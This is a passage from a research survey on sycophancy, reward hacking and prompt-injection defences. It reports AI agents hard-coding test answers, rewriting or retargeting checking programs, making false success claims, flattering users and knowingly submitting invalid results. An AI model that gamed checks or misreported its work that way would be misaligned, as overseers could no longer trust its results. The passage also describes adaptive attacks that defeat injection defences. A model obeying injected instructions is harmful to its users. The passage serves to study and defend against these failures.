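If half of the attempts succeed and *a* is 95%, an agent that makes false claims after only 10% of its failures is right about 90% of the time when it claims success, so a judge has good reason to consider the claim. If the agent makes false claims after 90% of its failures, the figure drops to 51% and the claim is almost worthless as evidence, even though its wording could be identical.

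Training can turn the first agent into the second. A judge that accepts claims of success gives a higher reward to failed attempts that include them, so training increases *b*. Accepting the claims may have been justified when training began, but the training itself makes them less reliable.

A judge that trusts an agent's claims about its own work too much is mainly making an error about evidence, though the error resembles a use–mention confusion. The judge goes from *the agent says the tests passed* to *the tests passed*, as if it had dropped a pair of quotation marks. People make the same step whenever they learn something from a newspaper or a doctor, and whether it is sound depends on how reliable the source is. The judge can understand that it is reading a claim and still trust it too much. Marking the agent's report as a quotation would describe it correctly, but the judge would still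 have to decide how far to believe it.

### Approval in place of benefit

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants in 2023. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 study also found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. This suggested a simple explanation, that people reward agreement and models learn to provide it.

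The best-known case came two years later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, encourage their anger and endorse impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't report testing the ratings-based reward on its own.

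Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, although none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

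A thumbs-up is usually an accurate sign that somebody liked a reply, but here it was mistaken for a sign that the reply did them good. This is a fairly ordinary case of taking a representation for its referent, not of misreading a quotation. Approval is a poor proxy for benefit, especially when the benefit depends on hearing something unwelcome or only becomes clear weeks later. The user with the broken calendar might click thumbs-down the next morning, but the rating from the night before would already be in the data.

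How often a model agrees with users is a poor measure of sycophancy, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only *inappropriate agreement*, where a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that it should have corrected or qualified. They wrote 3,298 messages from imaginary users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify, and gave them to fourteen models released up to early 2026. A judge model classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of a test sample, so small differences between models may be due to the judge's errors.

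Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 14% when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34% when the user didn't. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users and their profiles were artificial, so these figures don't show how often real users receive such replies.

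Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether people really do reward agreement. They took three public collections of human choices between replies and compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were:

| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
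| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People slightly preferred replies that agreed with the user, often in cases where the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, however, Chatbot Arena's volunteers, who compared replies on an open website, clearly favoured the more agreeable reply. The annotators for Community Alignment, a project to study differences in values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A reward model trained on one dataset could therefore learn to flatter people in situations where a model trained on the other would not.

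To find out when sycophancy appears during training, Yang and colleagues ran three tests on three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage. Training on people's preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Human approval may still be part of the cause, because many of the fine-tuning examples were written by other language models that had been through preference training and may have passed on their sycophancy.

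The evidence about earlier stages conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied thirteen checkpoints from five model families. Before fine-tuning, models rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected, but every later checkpoint did so. In Yang and colleagues' version of this test, models gave way often before fine-tuning, and usually less often at the end of training. Models that haven't been fine-tuned often produce garbled conversations, which makes the test hard to score. Both studies found that sycophancy can be present before preference training starts. Preference training seems to be one of several sources of sycophancy, and not the main one in these small models.

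A judge model can also introduce sycophancy by following its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness and empathy, and asked Claude to write a rubric for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony favoured replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. They then trained copies of a small model with these rubrics, and other copies with rubrics that rewarded the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, and the second group 36.9%. The gap was small but went the same way for all 20 values. In a repeat with 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

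A judge using the social-harmony rubric would be right to give a high score to a reply that did not correct the user's error. The fault would lie with the rubric, which rewarded harmony when its author presumably wanted replies that were both kind and correct. The judge would not have obeyed a hidden command or believed a false claim.

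## Specification gaming: passing the written test and missing its purpose

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that played a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for objects along the course, and the agent went round in circles collecting them. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) describes the boat repeatedly crashing into the wall and never finishing a lap. The agent earned every point under the game's own rules, without interfering with the score, but the points didn't measure how well it raced.

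Coding agents can game tests in a similar way. Suppose a developer asks for a function that checks whether a number is prime, and supplies tests for 2, 7, 9 and 15. A function that returns "yes" for 2 and 7 and "no" for everything else passes all four tests but is wrong about 3. This is called hard-coding because the program contains the expected answers instead of a method for working them out.

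### Flawed rewards and gamed tasks

Researchers often call such behaviour *reward hacking*, but they use the term loosely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats reward tampering as a special case of it. The term also covers two different problems. During training, a flawed reward can reinforce behaviour that the developer didn't want, as with the boat. After training, a model can cheat on a task described in its prompt, even though it no longer receives any reward. The two problems often occur together, because a model that earned reward by cheating on tests is likely to keep cheating. But a flawed reward can also teach flattery, which involves no cheating on a task, and a model can learn to cheat from something other than a flawed reward.

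One of those ways is imitation. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, set arithmetic puzzles in which a small program checks the answer and the model can edit that program. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept every attempt that passed the check, so about 1.2% of their roughly 15,600 examples were cheats. When they trained eight smaller models by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for passing the check, only two learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not, but when it was trained on o4-mini's examples first, the same reinforcement learning led it to cheat on 96% of the puzzles.

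A developer could have prevented this by repairing the check, or perhaps just by removing the cheats from the examples. A user of a finished model can do neither, but can change the prompt. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written description, so that a program could pass only by violating it. With a loosely worded prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of tasks. When the prompt included an instruction to stop and report any faulty test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, although o3 still cheated on 33%. On a harder set, letting models hand the task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

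Better prompts don't fix a flawed training reward, which would keep reinforcing cheating in the next model. A developer who fixes the reward may also still have a model that learned to cheat from another source.

### When the score and the goal part company

A test score or a point total is a *proxy*, a stand-in for something harder to measure. Since nearly every proxy is imperfect, a definition of reward hacking must specify which proxies were reasonable to begin with and how bad the outcome must be to count as hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define both by comparison with a *base policy*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the base policy represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving.

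As before, *R̂* is the observed reward and *R* the intended one. Let *E* be an average over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, with later steps counting for less. Let *m̂* and *m* be the averages of the two rewards under the base policy, and *σ̂* and *σ* their standard deviations. The correlation between the rewards is

```
r = E[ (R̂ − m̂)/σ̂ × (R − m)/σ ]
```

The observed reward counts as a proxy only if *r* is above zero. Now let *J*(π, *R*) be the average intended reward under a policy π, weighted in the same way. A policy that training has optimised for *R̂* is reward hacking if

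```
J(π, R) < J(base, R)
```

In words, the agent would have scored higher on the intended measure without optimisation. The proxy is *hackable* if this is true of some policy that maximises *R̂*.

An invented example shows how a good proxy can fail. A coding agent can do a task in four ways. *R̂* is how many of ten visible tests its program passes, and *R* is how many of ten typical uses the program handles correctly.

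| What the agent does | Share of base behaviour | *R̂* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough attempt | 33% | 3 | 2 |
| Decent attempt | 33% | 6 | 5 |
| Careful attempt | 33% | 9 | 8 |
| Hard-codes the answers | 1% | 10 | 0 |

The tests rank the three honest attempts correctly, and the base policy hard-codes only once in a hundred attempts, so the correlation is high, at 0.93. The base policy averages 6.04 on the tests and 4.95 on real uses. An agent that maximises *R̂* will always hard-code, scoring 10 on the tests and 0 on real uses. This is reward hacking because the agent does worse on real uses than the base policy. Optimisation has changed how often the agent hard-codes, but not either reward function.

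The result depends heavily on the base policy. If the agent already hard-coded a quarter of the time and split the rest equally among the honest attempts, the correlation would be only 0.09. Above 30%, the correlation would be negative, so the tests would no longer count as a proxy and the same hard-coding would not count as reward hacking, however bad the program. This matters if the base policy is an existing model that already cheats often.

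Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on simulated traffic, where a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The proxy was average speed, which is normally higher when journeys are shorter. When the researchers optimised for it, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the penalty for total journey time rose to about 25 times its level under the base policy.

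Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for unusual behaviour, so that training maximises

```
J(π, R̂) − λ × √χ²     where λ = σ̂ × √(1 − r²)
```

Here χ² measures how far the policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. For an agent that always makes the same choice in the coding example, χ² is 1/*p* − 1, where *p* is how often the base policy makes that choice. It is 99 for hard-coding and about 2 for a careful attempt. With λ at 0.88, a careful attempt scores 9 − 1.25 = 7.75, which is higher than hard-coding's 10 − 8.73 = 1.27. In the traffic simulation, the best version of the penalty reduced the loss from journey time to about half its level under the base policy.

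Skalse and colleagues had earlier proposed a stricter test that needs no base policy. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards the robot only for the attic. This proxy reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom would be safe by this test, because the proxy and the owner would never rank two choices in opposite orders.

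Such safe proxies are scarce. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one is constant. Safe imperfect proxies exist when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the policies on which it fails.

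### How often current models do it

Çağatan and Zhao's text gridworlds, which included the tomatoes, also have a boat race. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the intended reward measures its progress round the track. They trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on the game, stopping the larger model's training early to save money. Both models ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile. Their observed reward rose to about 22, but their intended reward ended near zero. Neither model had shown such a gap before training.

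Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the models found the loop immediately and never tried a lap. Neither finer-grained rewards nor prompts that encouraged exploration solved the same problem in another of their grids. But the models also had little to gain from a lap. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no training on the game, drove round the track and earned an intended reward of 48. Its observed reward was 24, almost the same as for going nowhere.

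The results for untrained models are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini also stepped back and forth, yet its intended reward, 12.7, was higher than its observed reward, 9.4. The prompt hadn't mentioned laps. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its intended reward rose from −9 to 22, so it had failed partly because it didn't know what the task was.

Researchers can compare a coding agent's scores on tests it sees with its scores on tests it doesn't. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for 30 large programming tasks, from file parsers to operating systems. For a database, the visible tests cover three kinds of query separately, and the held-out tests combine them. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the visible score minus the held-out score. Every model could reach the top visible score on every task, so visible scores alone did not distinguish the models.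 The gap is also an imperfect measure, because a program written in good faith may fail on combinations its author never tried. In the invented example above, even a careful attempt has a gap of one point.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, avoid this problem by planting a specific way to cheat and recording whether the agent takes it. In one task, the agent competes to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image file reveals the location of another file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to read the second file counts as cheating. They tested nine agents in September 2026 across ten categories. Six of the agents scored as follows:

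| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Creative writing | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 100% | 15% |

GPT-6 Sol seemed honest on software engineering tasks but cheated on others. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time with its developer's own software and 97% with a general-purpose alternative. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating, but one made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more. Phan and colleagues warn that a low cheating score shows only that an agent ignored the opportunities they planted.

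### Overwriting the test

In most of these examples the scoring process stays intact. Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles are harder to classify because the model can edit both the file that holds the puzzle, with a blank for the answer, and the file that holds the program that checks the answer. Suppose the puzzle is to make 23 from 2, 3 and 7, using each number once. The honest answer is 3 × 7 + 2. The model can also pass by rewriting the checking program so that it accepts anything, or by changing the target from 23 to 12 and answering 2 + 3 + 7.

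The models cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned from o4-mini's examples, always rewrote the checking program when it cheated. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, cheated on 61% of the puzzles, always by changing the target. Khalifa and colleagues think the examples taught the larger model a particular method as well as a willingness to cheat, though the two models also differ in size.

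Rewriting the checking program is reward tampering, since it replaces the process that produces the score. Changing the target is a borderline case. It resembles tampering because the checking program, though it still works as written, receives a false account of the puzzle. But the target is in the file that the model has to edit, and if the instructions had said only "make the test pass", changing it would look more like gaming a badly written task.

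Skalse and colleagues call the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering wherever its effects are visible. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition doesn't draw this line, and covers both the blocked on-ramps and a version of the tomato grid where the agent makes dry tomatoes look watered. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) likewise counts both hard-coded answers and edited test files as reward hacking, and reports explicit cases in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

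The distinction between tampering and specification gaming still matters in practice. When Zhong and colleagues made their test files read-only, models could no longer pass by editing them, but could still recognise a particular test and return the expected answer. Protecting the scoring process stops tampering, but an agent can still exploit whatever the process doesn't measure.

### A confusion, or just a bad proxy?

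An agent that games a specification may have understood it perfectly. It isn't obeying a quoted command, and it doesn't alter any record unless it also tampers. *Goodhart's law* can explain its behaviour without assuming that anyone is confused. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, following earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the *regressional* form, the proxy is only loosely related to the goal, such as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In the *extremal* form, optimisation leads to unusual behaviour for which the proxy and the goal are no longer related as before, such as the hard-coding in the worked example. In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for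 Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but adding words doesn't make an answer more informative. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines the *adversarial* form as someone deliberately gaming the proxy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make the law precise by treating a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. In the weak form of the law, pushing the measure too far is useless, and in the strong form it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. In the coding example, the discrepancy is 1 for every honest attempt and 10 for hard-coding, so selecting for the highest score selects the rare large discrepancy. The worst program has the largest discrepancy,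 so the discrepancy and the goal are not independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to such cases.

Goodhart's law applies to much more than specification gaming. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the adversarial form of the law to a model that actively manipulates its proxy, which would include reward tampering. This was a prediction in 2022, because the models in that study were too weak to attempt it, but in July 2026 agents tried to alter ExploitGym's scoring. The law also covers thumbs-up ratings that stop tracking what is good for users. It doesn't cover prompt injection, because a command in a web page isn't a measure of anything.

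However, the term "bad proxy" leaves out mistakes about what a score stands for. A developer who sees ten passes out of ten and releases the program has treated a report about ten inputs as if it were the program's quality. The developer could avoid this mistake without improving the tests, by remembering how little the score covers. Some models may make the same mistake. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models gave an explicit rationale in their reasoning for 72% of exploits, and suggests that they often regard an exploit as a legitimate solution. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% on the impossible tasks would also make sense if, before the prompt corrected it, the model had thought its task was to pass the tests.

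Other agents clearly knew the difference. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and 57.1% of their runs involved reward hacking. They often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, and prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. One of Phan and colleagues' transcripts is even harder to explain as confusion. Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein to demonstrate its abilities, and a checker had rejected seven of its designs. It reasoned that using a colleague's work would misrepresent what it could do and that it shouldn't look, but then immediately opened the colleague's file.

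Sometimes the agent cannot confuse the two rewards because it never learns what the intended one is. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the original version of Çağatan and Zhao's tests, acknowledges that such tasks can be considered unfair to the agent for this reason. The designer need not be confused either. A developer may know that the tests are incomplete and use them because nothing better exists, and training will still favour hard-coding. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit, produced by an evolutionary search, that was meant to generate its own signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Neither the circuit nor the search had beliefs, so neither could have been confused.

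Goodhart's law is therefore the better explanation of why specification gaming happens. We can use it to make predictions from the proxy, the goal and the amount of optimisation, and adding that someone mistook the proxy for the goal wouldn't improve them. The confusion matters later, when people act on the score. A company choosing between coding agents by SpecBench's visible tests would see full marks for all of them, and would need to remember that full marks only show that the agents passed those tests.

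## Marking data inside the model

Quotation marks are best suited to preventing prompt injection. They have no obvious use against specification gaming, because an agent can game a test without misreading any text. The email assistant that replied to Daniel needed some way to treat his message as quoted. Researchers have tried to provide one with methods that range from adding a few symbols to the prompt to changing how the model represents each word.

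### Marks written in the prompt

The simplest method doesn't change the model. The developer puts symbols such as << and >> around the untrusted text and tells the model never to obey anything between them. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this and two stronger methods in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, and called all three *spotlighting*. Their 1,000 test documents each contained an injection telling the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task. If the model wrote a summary and added that the document contained instructions to print a word, the attack had failed, because the model had mentioned the command without obeying it.

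With no defence, about 60% of the attacks worked on GPT-3.5. A warning alone made almost no difference, but a warning with symbols roughly halved the success rate. Hines and colleagues still advise against using symbols this way, because an attacker who learns the symbols can write them too, much as the visitor to the login page typed a quotation mark.

Their second method, *datamarking*, spreads the mark through the whole text. A program replaces every space with a symbol, so that "the delay was minor" becomes "the^delay^was^minor", and the prompt explains what the symbol means. An attacker can no longer escape by forging a closing mark. The attack success rate against GPT-3.5 fell to 3.1% for summarising the document and 8% for answering questions about it. The developer can also choose a new marker at random for each request. If the marker has five characters, each from a set of 30, an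 attacker has one chance in 24.3 million of guessing it.

The third method encodes the entire text, for example in base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits that capable models can decode. This reduced the attacks' success rate against GPT-3.5 to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions. However, encoding the text made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 still performed well.

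Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers an explanation, based on a version that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. In this account, the markers worked mainly by breaking up the injection's tokens, which made the model less likely to react to the trigger phrases. If that is right, the markers were damaging the command rather than acting as quotation marks, while leaving enough of the email intact for the model to summarise it.

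In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, most of them at success rates above 90%. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against one of these defences, spotlighting, but an automated search for better wording raised this to over 95%. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as using delimiters, so they may have tested only that form, which its inventors advised against.

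Hines and colleagues had already compared their method to an insecure telephone system. Early networks carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. Engineers moved the signals to high frequencies, which kept conversations from triggering them by accident, but people learned to imitate the tones and make free long-distance calls. Later networks solved the problem by giving the signals a separate channel. Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do the same in existing language models.

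### Training a model to respect the marks

Marks in a prompt compete with the style of the text, which Ye and colleagues found can affect a model's internal state more than role tags do. Training might give the marks more effect. In StruQ, a method by Chen and colleagues, reserved tokens divide the input into an instruction part and a data part, and fine-tuning teaches the model to follow only instructions in the first part. An outsider can't forge the division as long as the application removes the reserved tokens from incoming text. StruQ requires retraining the model and changing its interface, which may be difficult when another company controls the weights (*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, 2026).

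SecAlign, from an overlapping group of researchers, uses preference training. On inputs that contain an injection, it trains the model to prefer replies that do the user's task over replies that follow the injected instruction.

The original tests of both methods included GCG, an attack that uses the model's own weights to search for a string of tokens that will make it obey. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) repeated these tests on 50 examples. The original code had optimised the attack for one prompt format and then tested it with another, which probably made the defences look better than they were:

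| Defence and model | Attack success, as first reported | Attack success, when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama 3 8B | 4% | 42% |
| StruQ, Mistral 7B | 15% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Llama 3 8B | 0% | 6% |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B | 1% | 18% |

SecAlign held up much better here, but not against stronger attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a later version, from 2% with fixed attacks to 96%. They also made a model trained with StruQ print the attacker's chosen phrase in every case they tried. Most of their attempts against these trained defences imitated system messages. With StruQ, the imitation was in the data part of the input, so the model obeyed text that sounded like an instruction despite its position, as the role-confusion account would predict.

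Training can work better if it includes attacks optimised against the model. *SecPO* (2026) takes this approach and reports that three adaptive attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% against Meta-SecAlign, with no loss on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. None of the three attacks was the kind used in training, so the model's resistance was not limited to that kind.

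Another approach is to rank the sources. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and both take priority over text from tools and web pages. A model can use this ranking to choose between conflicting instructions, but not to decide whether a sentence is an instruction at all. The question about a group of crows didn't conflict with any instruction, so a model could respect the ranking and still answer it. Ye and colleagues also cite studies in which models broke the hierarchy, and one in which a model had learned in training to go by a passage's position instead of its role.

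### A different embedding for data

A language model first converts each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called its *embedding*. The word "transfer" has the same embedding in a user's request and in a stranger's email, so the model has to distinguish the two from context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives tokens a different embedding when they are data.

ASIDE takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

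```
(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, ...)  →  (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, ...)
```

If an embedding were only four numbers long, a token with the embedding (3, 1, 2, 5) in an instruction would have the embedding (−1, 3, −5, 2) in data. The two vectors have the same length. They are at right angles because multiplying them number by number and adding the results gives −3 + 3 − 10 + 10 = 0. The rotation is fixed, so the model has no extra parameters to learn. Learning separate embeddings for data would have doubled the size of the embedding layer and required a great deal of training text with every token labelled as instruction or data.

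The application supplies the labels. For instance, an email program labels the user's request as instruction and every email as data. A stranger can't forge these labels by writing something in an email, as they could with symbols in a prompt.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using ASIDE on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks with standard embeddings, using special tokens and a prompt to mark the data. ASIDE raised the separation score, which measures how reliably a model answers a probe sentence placed in its instructions but not one placed in its data, by 12.3 (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 (Mistral 7B) percentage points.

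Part of Mistral's gain may have come from answering fewer probes in general, since the share it answered when they were instructions fell from 45% to 25%. Zverev and colleagues attribute this fall to a brittle measure, because Mistral did slightly better on another test of usefulness.

They also tested ISE, an earlier method by Wu and colleagues that adds a learned list of numbers, or offset, to each embedding according to the token's role. The average attack success rates across the six models, with those for ISE calculated from the results for each model, were:

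| Benchmark | Special tokens and prompt | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ's attacks, after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ's attacks, before and after the data | 45% | 50.8% | 36% |

ISE barely helped, and on the last benchmark it did worse than special tokens. ASIDE had lower average attack success on all four benchmarks, but its gain on the last came almost entirely from two models. Qwen3 8B fell from 45.3% to 7.6%, and Mistral from 24.3% to 10.8%. The average for the other four models fell only from about 50% to 49%. For attacks typed by the user, average success fell by about nine points on two benchmarks and three on another, and did not change on the fourth.

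Several experiments on the models' internal states suggest that the rotation itself caused the gains. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer with either ASIDE or ISE. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the standard model's level with ISE but stayed highest with ASIDE. Of the eight rotation angles Zverev and colleagues tried on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees gave the best separation.

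The most informative experiment kept the probe sentences in the data but gave their tokens the embeddings used for instructions. The ASIDE model then obeyed them almost twice as often. Ye and colleagues had shown that rewording an injection changes how often it succeeds. This experiment changed only the embeddings, so it is much more direct evidence that a model's internal representation of a text's role affects whether the model obeys it.

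The main tables of *ASIDE* include only static attacks, and Zverev and colleagues report no adaptive ones. Static scores can mislead readers about which kind of mark is stronger. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) calculates that ASIDE closed 48% of the gap between the original separation score and a perfect one, while carefully worded prompts on GPT-4 closed 94%. GPT-4 had helped to write the test, but a larger problem is that the test includes no attacker trying to imitate the developer's wording.

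### Adaptive tests of marks inside the model

Most adaptive tests of embedding methods use gradient-based attacks such as GCG. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), GCG succeeded in 64% of cases when instructions and data were plain text, 79% when delimiters separated them and 38% with ISE. Delimiters therefore did worse than plain text. ISE helped considerably, though it made little difference to the fixed attacks in *ASIDE*. The two studies trained their models differently, so it is hard to say how much ISE helps in general.

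ISE marks tokens only as they enter the model, and later layers can lose the mark. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds the mark again at every layer and reports that this made models 1.6 to 9.2 times as robust to gradient-based attacks.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, went further by changing the model's attention. At each layer, attention gives every earlier token a score that determines how much it contributes to the token the model is working on. Normally the score depends only on the two tokens' representations, *q* and *k*. Zhang and colleagues add a number *B* that depends on where the tokens came from:

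```
score = (q · k) / √d + B(source of q, source of k)
```

Here *d* is the length of the lists *q* and *k*. *B* starts at zero for most pairs of sources but is strongly negative when the model's own reply or the user's text attends to untrusted text. The model converts scores into weights with an exponential function, so a *B* of −5 would divide an untrusted token's weight by about 150 before the weights are scaled to sum to one.

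With this change, no more than 0.03% of fixed attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B on three datasets unlike its training data. GCG's success rate fell from 50.7% to 1.4%, and that of a second gradient-based attack fell from about 48% to either 0.9% or 1.6% (the paper's text and table give different figures). When Zhang and colleagues removed *B* from the trained models but kept the source labels in the embeddings, between 12% and 98% of the attacks on unfamiliar data succeeded. The labels alone did very little, although a model trained without *B* might have learned to use them better.

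These rates are impressive, but the defence suppresses untrusted text rather than quoting it. In the training data, and in the test set made the same way, only the injected sentence was labelled untrusted, and the text around it counted as permitted. A real email program can detect that a whole message came from outside, but not which sentence in it is an attack. If it labelled all of Daniel's message as untrusted, the assistant would have trouble reading the part it was supposed to summarise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate content in the untrusted category just as strongly as injections.

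Low success rates for GCG are also limited evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, and generally recommend attacks that change the wording directly, including attacks by people. When *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static with adaptive attacks, every type of defence it tested did worse against the adaptive ones.

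### Is a perfect mark impossible?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that there is a limit to what any mark of this kind can achieve. Suppose that someone sees one of a model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with each equally likely. How well they can do depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two groups of representations, which is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Even the best possible method of guessing will be wrong with probability

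```
error = (1 − TV) / 2
```

If TV is 0.98, the error is (1 − 0.98)/2, or 1%. That might be acceptable for accidental commands like Daniel's, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing as trusted text, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 87%. If TV were 0.999998, the error would be one in a million, and the chance over 200 attempts would be 0.02%. By the formula, any overlap makes perfect identification impossible, but we can't tell whether the remaining error matters without a value for TV.

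That value is hard to find because attackers choose their text. A model might separate ordinary emails from instructions almost perfectly and still confuse them when an attacker writes an email to resemble an instruction. Pant and colleagues extend their bound to this case, but don't estimate how small an attacker could make TV.

Pant and colleagues prove the overlap between the groups only for a standard model's initial embeddings, where the word "the" has the same numbers whoever wrote it. But the model acts on later, *contextual* representations, which also reflect the surrounding text. For these, the researchers assume the overlap and support the assumption with measurements from Llama 3.1 8B, comparing 300 system prompts with 300 user messages. The distance between the groups was greatest in the middle of the model and smaller in its last layers. However, this distance can't be converted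 into TV and doesn't show whether the groups overlap. The two groups also differed in subject and style, so the measurements don't isolate the effect of a text's source.

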